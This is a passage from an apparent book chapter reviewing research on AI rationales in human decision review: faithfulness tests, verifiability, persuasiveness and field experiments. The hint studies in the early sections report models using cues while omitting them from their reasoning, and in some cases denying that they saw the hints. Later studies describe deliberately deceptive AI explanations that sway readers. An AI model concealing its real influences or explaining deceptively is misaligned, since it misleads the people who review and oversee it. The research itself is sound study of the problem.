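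The dispatcher can recognize the bad reason by reading it, and she can find the omission by checking the list on the wall. But she can't tell from the screen that the crew's note had an influence. Someone has to experiment on the software to find that out.

### Testing whether a rationale is faithful

In the usual experiment, a tester adds a consideration to the input, checks whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the rationale mentions the consideration. A tester could run 100 past cases twice, once as recorded and once with a note that the crew prefers the General. Suppose the proposal switches to the General in 20 cases, and the rationale mentions the crew's preference in five of them. The acknowledgment rate is 5/20 = 25%. The other 80 cases don't count because the note didn't change the proposal, so there was no influence to report.

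Turpin and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added misleading cues to reasoning problems, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written step-by-step reasoning.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the cue more often than ordinary models, which rarely did, though the rates varied a lot between cues. Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models said they saw no hints in a question while using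 them.

The length of a model's reasoning is no guide to whether it is faithful. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. But *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* compared faithful and unfaithful responses to the same prompt and found the unfaithful one shorter in 69% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download). Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models were least likely to mention "consistency" hints (35.5%)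 and hints that invited them to agree with the user (53.9%). The crew's note in the dispatcher's case also invites the model to agree.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts but in only 28.6% of their answers. This result matters more for human review, because a dispatcher normally sees only the answer. An answer is usually a brief summary, so it may omit the hint along with much else. The search may also have counted passages that mention a hint without admitting its influence. It is therefore weak evidence for Young's suggestion that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment.

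The measured rate of faithful rationales depends on how they are classified. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed hardly more than by chance. So a rise from 39% in one study to 60% in another does not necessarily mean that models have improved.

Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint may draw the model's attention to an argument that it then really follows, much as a student who has glimpsed the answer to a geometry problem may go on to find a real proof. The proof would explain why she is sure of the answer, though not why she tried to prove that answer in particular. Leaving out the hint is a clearer failure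 when the model would have given the hinted answer regardless of the argument.

Other tests change the rationale but not the question. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on its answers varied substantially between tasks. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test in which the model edits its own rationale to support a different answer, then answers the question again with the edited version in the prompt. If its answer switches, the original rationale counts as faithful. This standard is generous, because a switch shows that a rationale can sway the model but is not evidence that the original rationale produced the original answer.

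*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures something closer to what a reviewer needs, namely whether a rationale helps predict what the model will do in similar cases. A second model predicts the first model's answers to altered questions, with and without seeing the rationale:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it.

Someone who believed the argument about the artery would expect the software to send a patient with a broken wrist to the nearest hospital. If the software follows the crew's note instead, that prediction will be wrong. The paper concludes that models' explanations of themselves help with such predictions. This finding is compatible with the low rates of acknowledgment in the hint tests, because a rationale can leave out one influence and describe the others correctly.

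None of these tests directly examines the process that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that they are all proxies resting on different assumptions, so their results can vary between tasks and models. For some questions, a developer can avoid the problem by computing the answer from the rationale itself. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a program, then ran the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of the calculation, as MYCIN's rules were. But this works only for questions that a program can express, and it does not explain why the model wrote that program.

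Even with a perfect test of faithfulness, the dispatcher would not know which proposals are right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between its measures of unfaithfulness and the correctness of the answer. Answers that depended more on steps outside their stated support tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, but a developer can measure that uncertainty directly.

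### The argument for checkable rationales

A rationale's faithfulness may not help a reviewer pick out the right proposals. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that a rationale helps when it gives the reviewer an opportunity to verify the proposal.

1. To do better than both the AI and herself alone, a reviewer must be able to tell which proposals are right.
2. A rationale helps her tell only if she can use it to verify the proposal. Knowing how the AI reached it is usually not enough.
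3. Verifying helps only if it takes less effort than deciding alone.

Conclusion: rationales improve on both the AI and the reviewer only if they make checking cheaper than deciding alone.

Premise 1 is slightly too strong. Ruth, the dispatcher in the previous section who was good at difficult cases, beat the AI by taking over the proposals with low confidence levels, without recognizing any particular mistake. But she could do this because of the confidence levels, and Fok and Weld are asking what a rationale adds.

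They support premise 2 by noting that an AI can be wrong for a credible reason or right for a bad one. In one of their examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlights look reasonable, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The same kind of highlighting works well when the question is where Einstein was born, because a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to answer it. The premise has exceptions. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a report of its reasoning exposes a serious fault, even though the patient may still have cancer.

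Premise 3 relies on the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Coloring a large map with three colors so that no neighboring regions share a color can take an enormous amount of searching, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once. A rationale doesn't have to make checking that easy. Fok and Weld think that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would probably be enough.

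A little arithmetic shows how much cheaper checking must be. Suppose deciding alone takes *d* seconds, checking takes *c* seconds, and a share *p* of proposals are right. If a proposal fails the check, the reviewer has to start again on her own. The average time is then *c* + (1 − *p*)*d*, which is less than *d* only if

*c* < *pd*.

If a reviewer needs a minute to make a decision alone, checking an AI's proposal first saves time on average only if the check takes less than 48 seconds when the AI is right 80% of the time, or less than 30 seconds when it is right half of the time.

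Fok and Weld also use a maze to show what a rationale must contain. A highlighted path to an exit is enough to show that a maze has a way out. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them proves very little, and they expect people would need to see the shortest path to each of the three. The dispatcher also has to compare options. Reasons for the University Hospital don't show that it is better than the General, so a checkable rationale has to give the driving time and available treatment for both.

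As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's recommendations and confidence levels were enough without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgment.

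The argument is less useful where the outcome depends partly on chance. A judge cannot verify from any rationale that a defendant will reoffend. The dispatcher can at most confirm that the University Hospital gives her patient the better chance, and the patient may still do badly there.

### Experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested premise 3 by varying how much effort it took to check the AI's proposals. Online participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, and in pilot tests people working alone were right about 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the proposed exit, and others also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze. When the proposal was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. Participants practised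 with feedback and then worked without it.

In the main experiment, with 340 participants, the highlights made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but they reduced overreliance in large ones (50 by 50 squares). This fits the argument, because people can find their way out of a small maze about as quickly as they can check the path, but in a large one, tracing a highlighted line is far less work than searching.

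Another group got the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on). They followed wrong proposals more often than people who saw highlights, in both medium and large mazes, and about as often as people who got no explanation. The directions contained enough information to catch the mistake, but matching them to the maze took too much work.

The benefit of checking also mattered. In an experiment with 114 people, participants earned one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they followed fewer wrong proposals at the higher rate. If a fifth of proposals are wrong, perfect checking is worth at most about a fifth of a cent per maze at the lower rate and ten cents at the higher one. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), participants in a further experiment could give up part of their pay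 for the AI's help, and they valued that help more when the maze was harder and the explanation simpler.

When the highlighted path changed color after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong proposal, but only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong proposals each, so the true rate could easily be a few percent. More importantly, software that can detect where its path crosses a wall has already found its mistake and should look for another exit instead of showing the mistake to a person. Even the plain highlights were unusually helpful, because Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong proposal had a visible fault. A language model that picks the wrong hospital may write a rationale with no visible fault.

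### Decisions that are hard in a different way

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports an apparently opposite result. Its 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple classifier proposed an answer, and half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced its answer. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong.

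To measure difficulty, the researchers looked at how far people disagreed when they had no help. If a share *a* of them chose the most popular answer, the difficulty was

*D* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8,

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the five answers are equally popular. A biography on which 84% agreed has a difficulty of 0.2, and one on which 60% agreed has a difficulty of 0.5.

On easy biographies, people with highlights followed the wrong proposal less often than people without them. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and the trend reversed slightly for the hardest ones. The evidence is moderate because the change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy, and few of the 14 biographies were very easy or very hard.

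The two sets of findings can both be right because the tasks were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one answer that anyone can recognize once they see the path. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but several answers remain plausible, and the highlighted words don't show which is correct. Participants could therefore check a proposal about a hard biography only if they more or less knew the answer already.

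Dispatch decisions contain both kinds. Finding out which of a dozen hospitals has a free clot-removal team is like the maze, because the answer is tedious to find but quick to confirm. Judging from a crew's description whether a large artery is blocked is like the hard biography. A rationale can save the dispatcher much of the search for a hospital, but if the symptoms are ambiguous, repeating them with some words emphasized will not help her much.

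### When an unfaithful rationale is good enough

Fok and Weld think that for a single decision taken in isolation, faithfulness matters less than being able to verify the answer. On this view, if the argument about the artery is sound, it matters less that the software really followed the crew's note. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be good. A perfectly faithful account, on the other hand, can be useless. A list of all the numerical weights in a large statistical model would show exactly how it reached its decision, but no reviewer could use the list to check that decision.

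This is right when the reviewer can check the whole argument, but she usually can't. The dispatcher has to trust the judgment about the artery, which makes sense if the software assessed the symptoms and is good at that. Here it did not assess them, so the rationale makes the judgment look better supported than it is.

The problem gets worse with daily use. After reading sensible arguments about symptoms for a few weeks, she may conclude that the software is good at recognizing strokes, and rely on it for a patient whose crew has typed in the wrong hospital. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn an AI's capabilities over time.

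For some decisions, the real reason matters even if the stated one is correct. Suppose a bank's software rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity but states that her income is too low. The loan officer can check the income in seconds, and the bank might be entitled to refuse her for that reason. But the software approves other applicants with the same income, which the officer can't discover from this applicant's file. Someone would have to apply the faithfulness test by changing the recorded ethnicity, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the decision changes.

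People who repair a system also need to know what actually caused its error. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but misclassifies the cyclist as a static sign. The car's stated reasoning is that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe this will look for a failure to detect the cyclist, when the fault is in the classification.

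### Persuasiveness and truth

A reviewer who can't check a rationale may still find it convincing. This can do harm unless right proposals come with more convincing rationales than wrong ones, and there is little reason to expect that, because a language model can write an argument for almost any answer.

Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, had nine language models choose the better of two arguments on a controversial topic and explain the choice. They kept only the 30 pairs on which every model agreed with human annotators, and asked people which of two models' rationales was more persuasive. A model scored one point for each rival it beat and half a point for a tie. Llama2-70B-chat averaged 7.0, GPT-4 5.7 and Llama2-13B-chat 2.3. All the models defended the same choices, so the differences must come from the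 writing. The experiment did not include wrong choices, but Elaraby and colleagues cite work by Ajwani and colleagues in which language models argued convincingly for wrong answers about whether one sentence follows from another.

Explaining why the other argument lost contributed most to persuasiveness, but reviewers also need that comparison with the alternative to check a rationale. Explaining what is wrong with the General makes an accurate rationale more useful to the dispatcher, but it also makes an inaccurate one more dangerous.

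In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers to 100 commonsense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a rationale for and a rationale against both the right answer and a wrong one. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without a rationale come from an earlier study of the same questions.

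| Rationale shown | Right answer, social | Wrong answer, social | Right answer, general | Wrong answer, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised the ratings of those answers by almost half a point, and arguments against right answers lowered theirs by more than a point. Even arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt. When each answer came with a supporting rationale, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers fell from almost two points to about one. The rationales added no evidence about the situation, and the questions were about common sense, on which people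 hardly need advice.

Some of the change may have occurred because the earlier study used different raters. But that can't explain why ratings of wrong answers went up with supporting rationales and down with opposing ones.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested explanations for false claims more directly. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. For the wrong verdicts, the researchers introduced the deception themselves by having the model complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because...". An AI that first picks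 the wrong hospital and then writes a justification would produce similar text.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Participants who scored well on a reflective-thinking test were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more easily convinced by a deceptive explanation of it.

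Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 to 0.40 points. This does not show that lies are inherently more convincing, because someone who already believes a true headline can change her rating much more when a deceptive explanation contradicts her than when an honest one agrees with her. The results for headlines are also more reliable than those for trivia. One trivia statement, that the black box in a plane is black, was marked as true, although flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation said.

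Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the stated reason did not support the verdict than when it did. The difference was similar in size for true headlines but not statistically significant. A dispatcher could check whether a reason supports the proposal, for instance by asking whether "the General is eleven minutes closer" is enough to show that the General is better. But if the rationale draws a valid conclusion from misstated facts, checking its logic will not reveal the error.

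## Whether rationales improve the reviewer's decisions

To test whether a rationale helps, an experimenter has to give some people a proposal with its rationale and others the same proposal without it. Comparing people who see both with people who get no help is misleading, because it counts the proposal's effect as the rationale's. In the worked example from the first section, the dispatcher got 70 decisions in 100 right alone, 82 with proposals and confidence levels, and 81 when the software added rationales. A developer could truthfully report that she got 11 more decisions right with software that gives rationales, even though adding the rationales lowered her score by one.

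For two-way choices, the effect of adding a rationale is

change in accuracy = *p*Δ*r* − (1 − *p*)Δ*w*,

where *p* is the share of proposals that are right, Δ*r* is the rise in the share of right proposals that the reviewer follows, and Δ*w* is the rise in the share of wrong ones. The dispatcher followed 3.75 points more of the right proposals and 20 points more of the wrong ones, which gives 0.8 × 3.75 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.

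A merely persuasive rationale will probably make a fairly discerning reviewer follow more of the AI's wrong proposals without adding as many right ones, because the reviewer already follows most of the right ones. Before the rationales, the dispatcher followed 95% of right proposals and 70% of wrong ones, so those rates could rise by at most 5 and 30 percentage points. If both rates rose by the same number of points, accuracy would improve whenever the AI is right more than half the time. A discerning reviewer could even become more accurate than the AI, though one who follows every proposal is only as accurate as the AI.

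### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

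People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, people with AI would score about six points higher than people alone and about two points lower than the better of the two. Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to either result.

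Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers consider shifting their attention from explanations and confidence levels to other factors. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because an average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing anywhere, or that they add five points in half of the experiments and take away five in the other half. The results varied widely. When the researchers compared human-AI teams with the better of the human or the AI alone, they attributed 97.7% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance. They suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

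Whether people or the AI were better at the task did matter. When people alone outperformed the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
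|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI detects fake hotel reviews better alone than with people, even though the averages over the two tasks suggest complementarity: 68% for people, 73% for the AI and 79.5% for the team. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This matters for rationales because a person has to know something about birds to notice that an argument about a bird is wrong.

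*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. This meta-analysis covers experiments, with 7,706 participants in total, that compared AI support with and without explanations. On average, explanations improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of biased results reported larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation did not significantly change the effect.

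*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal and colleagues, is an early report of the problem behind these averages. In its experiments, explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations and did not improve the human-AI team's performance. Later researchers have often treated this as a warning about explanations in general, but the paper and most of the studies in the two meta-analyses predate language models that can write a fluent paragraph in support of any proposal. Experiments with such rationales are more recent.

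### Screening innovations at MIT Solve

The largest field experiment of this kind took place at MIT Solve, a platform that runs annual contests for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 submissions to a health equity contest met the minimum standard for the next round. Some criteria were objective and could be checked by looking up facts, while others were subjective.

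GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, or the same recommendation with a rationale. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the rationale.

The researchers' conclusions changed considerably between versions of the paper. In the first version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues found that evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those without. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one, but on objective criteria the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts reacted similarly.

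These results measure how much evaluators relied on the AI, not whether their decisions were right. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the paper, still called the version with rationales "particularly effective" because evaluators were more likely to follow it.

The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), did examine decision quality and found that both groups with AI made better decisions than people alone. Rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions compared with recommendations alone, and there were signs that they led evaluators to reject promising but unconventional projects.

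The 2026 version is more critical of rationales. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), it concludes that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Rationales made evaluators particularly likely to follow advice to reject, even when it was wrong, so they rejected more submissions that an expert panel thought should advance. Another paper, *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), takes this to suggest that the cleanest screening design withholds rationales.

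In the 2025 version, the group with rationales did better than people alone, but in the 2026 version it did not. Both versions have the same numbers of evaluators and submissions, so the change probably comes from the analysis, perhaps from how the researchers determined which decisions were right. A finding that depends on such choices is less secure than its latest wording suggests. The only result common to both versions is that rationales did not improve on bare recommendations.

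Even the 2026 result doesn't necessarily mean that rationales made decisions worse. Suppose recommendations without rationales raise accuracy by five points and recommendations with them by three, each with a margin of error of four points. Only the first improvement is statistically significant, but the two effects could easily be equal.

According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators in the 2026 version agreed with the AI's recommendation about 75% of the time in both groups that saw it, compared with 54% in the group that did not. If that is correct, the two groups with AI differed less in how often they followed it than in which recommendations they followed. The experiment measured correctness against the judgment of four experts, so it can show that rationales moved evaluators away from the experts, but not that the rejected projects would have succeeded.

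Whether more rejections are bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose rationales lead reviewers to reject six weak submissions and two good ones that they would otherwise have advanced. At an early stage, advancing a weak submission only gives the organizers another round of reading, while rejecting a good one loses it. If losing a good submission is more than three times as bad as advancing a weak one, the rationales do harm, even though they prevent more mistakes than they cause. In fraud detection, where an unnecessary investigation may do little harm and a missed case a lot, the same push toward caution could be useful.

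### Plain and persuasive rationales

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rationale that argues hard for its proposal misleads people more than a neutral one. Of the 320 online participants, some judged from census data whether a person earned above a threshold, and others judged whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

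A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a rationale that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. After six practice cases, everyone decided 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. This feedback gave participants a better chance to notice the AI's mistakes than a dispatcher usually has.

The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive rationales would lower accuracy, increase reliance and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (*p* = 0.44), and there was no evidence that the rationales affected how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. Reliance did differ (*p* = 0.03), but not in the expected order. It was significantly higher with neutral rationales than with the prediction alone, and the increase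 tapered off with extremely persuasive rationales, possibly because exaggeration put some people off.

The researchers ran exploratory analyses to find out why greater reliance on a fairly accurate AI did not improve accuracy. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the results are weaker evidence. Participants who saw only predictions followed the right ones noticeably more often than the wrong ones. With rationales, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more.

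If the AI is right 70% of the time and reliance on right and wrong predictions each rises by five points, the formula at the start of this section gives an accuracy gain of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. The gain disappears if reliance on wrong predictions rises about 2.3 times as much as reliance on right ones. Each of the four groups made about 1,600 decisions, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is at least three points. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a small benefit or loss.

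Two other exploratory results point the same way. People who saw extremely persuasive rationales took much longer to decide, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared. The share of participants who were more accurate than the AI was 30% with predictions alone, 31% with neutral rationales, 23% with somewhat persuasive ones and 24% with extremely persuasive ones. The differences in these shares were not statistically significant, and each participant judged only 20 cases, so some will have beaten the AI by luck.

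### How an explanation can work against itself

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to find out why explanations lead people to accept wrong advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw a classifier's advice and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car, such as its brand, had contributed to the advice. The classifier was originally right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce recognizable mistakes.

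The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had opposing effects on whether people accepted wrong advice. People who found the AI transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. Transparency had no comparable effects on whether people accepted right advice.

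An explanation gives people a reason to look more closely and also a reason to think that they don't need to. The balance may differ between tasks, which could explain why studies of explanations disagree so often. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism but does not establish it, because only the explanation was randomized. Participants answered the questions about transparency, trust and responsibility after finishing all 12 cars, so those who had often followed the AI may have reported more trust because they had followed it.

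The participants also never learned which answers were right. A dispatcher who finds out that several well-explained proposals were wrong may lose the impression of competence that misled the participants.

### Rationales that cite evidence

Some rationales seem to help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with 16 AI systems that entrants had built for the tournament. One part of the game included 1,440 decisions. In each, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence level and a rationale, and then gave a final answer.

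One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The first AI reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The second answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and explained its answer clearly. The wrong answer had the higher confidence, but anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can confirm that nitrogen, element 7, is right. The team kept its original answer, nitrogen.

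Across the tournament, teams switched from a wrong answer to a right one 12% more often when rationales cited specific clues from the question. On one question, the first AI agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while the second disagreed with 80% confidence. The players read both rationales, preferred the second AI's citation because it came from the question itself, and switched to the right answer.

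The 12% doesn't show that citing clues caused the improvement, as Gor and colleagues acknowledge. An AI that understands a question well is more likely both to cite the relevant clue and to be right, so players might have followed it without the citation. The teams got 81.7% of their final answers right, compared with 42.8% of their initial ones. That is slightly better than the 77.6% someone would have got by always picking the right AI answer when there was one. But nobody can tell how much the rationales contributed, because every team saw them and there is no comparison with bare answers.

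The rationales may have played a small part. A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted what players mentioned when they revised an answer. Players cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0% and a rationale in 4.4%, though they may not have mentioned everything that influenced them.

Gor and colleagues also compared the features of rationales that predicted right answers with those that predicted players' trust. How well a rationale showed an understanding of the question predicted with 76% accuracy whether the AI was right, and the coherence of its reasoning did so with 72% accuracy. More superficial features, such as whether the rationale contained quotations (70% accuracy), predicted players' choices. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both the AI's correctness and players' choices. A developer who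 wants persuasive rationales to be right more often should therefore start with specific evidence. But a model can also quote an irrelevant clue, which could mislead players who are drawn to quotations.

### Controlled studies that found a benefit

Randomized experiments provide better evidence that explanations can raise accuracy. One is the maze experiment in the previous section, where a highlighted path helped people reject wrong exits in large mazes. In another, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) gave visitors to a public art festival a mushroom-picking task and concluded that explanations improved their decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite this result as a sign that the effect of explanations may depend on the task.

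*Preference for Explainable AI* reports an experiment in which explanations made decisions more accurate by complementing information that participants had and the AI lacked. Participants still undervalued the explanations, apparently because they did not think through how they would use them in different cases.

The dispatcher could benefit in the same way. Suppose she has just heard that the bridge on the way to the University Hospital is closed. If the screen shows only "University Hospital, 80%", she doesn't know whether the software has taken the closure into account. If she rejects the proposal because of the bridge, she may be counting the closure twice, since the software may already have allowed for a detour. If the rationale reads "twenty minutes by the bridge", she can see that the software hasn't accounted for the closure and that its driving time is wrong. She doesn't have to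 check the rest of the argument or know whether a large artery is blocked.

This is a partial exception to Fok and Weld's argument that a rationale helps only if the reviewer can use it to verify the proposal. She can't tell from the closed bridge alone which hospital is better, but she knows which part of the calculation to redo.

Explanations can also make decisions fairer. In the main experiment of *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real loans of $10,000 using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalized applicants who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. This is a worse decision by the lender's standard but may be better for equal treatment. However, when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided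 the explanations, which suggests that reviewers with the wrong incentives may not want to know why an AI made its proposal.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar benefit for simulated parole decisions. The researchers invented both the recommendations and the explanations to control the bias in each. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a real system's explanations may not reveal its bias as clearly.

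Rationales may also help reviewers make better decisions later, without the AI. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes explaining why the AI chose its option over the one a person would probably have chosen. It argues that people who ask "why this treatment?" usually mean "why this treatment and not the other?" For a dispatcher who tends to choose the nearest hospital, the rationale would address driving time directly. An experiment that counts only correct decisions made with the AI would miss any improvement in her own judgment.

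### Explaining the uncertainty instead of the verdict

All the rationales so far support a proposal. Software could instead explain why the proposal is uncertain. The dispatcher's screen might read: "University Hospital, 80%. The weak arm and face suggest a blocked large artery, but the crew reports that the patient's speech is normal, which makes a blockage less likely." She would then know what to ask the crew.

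Sun, Warren and colleagues (2026) developed a method of this kind in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. A fact-checking model is often uncertain because its pieces of evidence conflict, and an explanation of the conflict could be more useful than another argument for "true" or "false". The researchers used automatic measures and human judges to evaluate the quality of the explanations, but a reviewer may rate an explanation highly without making better decisions.

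*Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) did measure decisions, in a related fact-checking experiment that varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether it was right. Participants could open the underlying evidence whenever they wanted. They relied on it in every condition, but opened it less often when they had an explanation in ordinary language. When the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed, they went back to the evidence. This is sensible as long as flawed explanations look flawed, but a wrong explanation that sounds complete gives people no reason to open the evidence that would reveal the error.

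The simplest alternative to a rationale is a probability alone. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers called this a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. In August 2026 they revised it, dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they had tested fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of support works best for every task.

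The revised result is still some evidence that seeing a probability helps people reject wrong answers. A *p*-value of 0.055 is hardly different from one of 0.045, and the difference between the two rates is large. But the result covers only cases in which the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show whether people who saw a probability also rejected more right answers.

### What best accounts for the split

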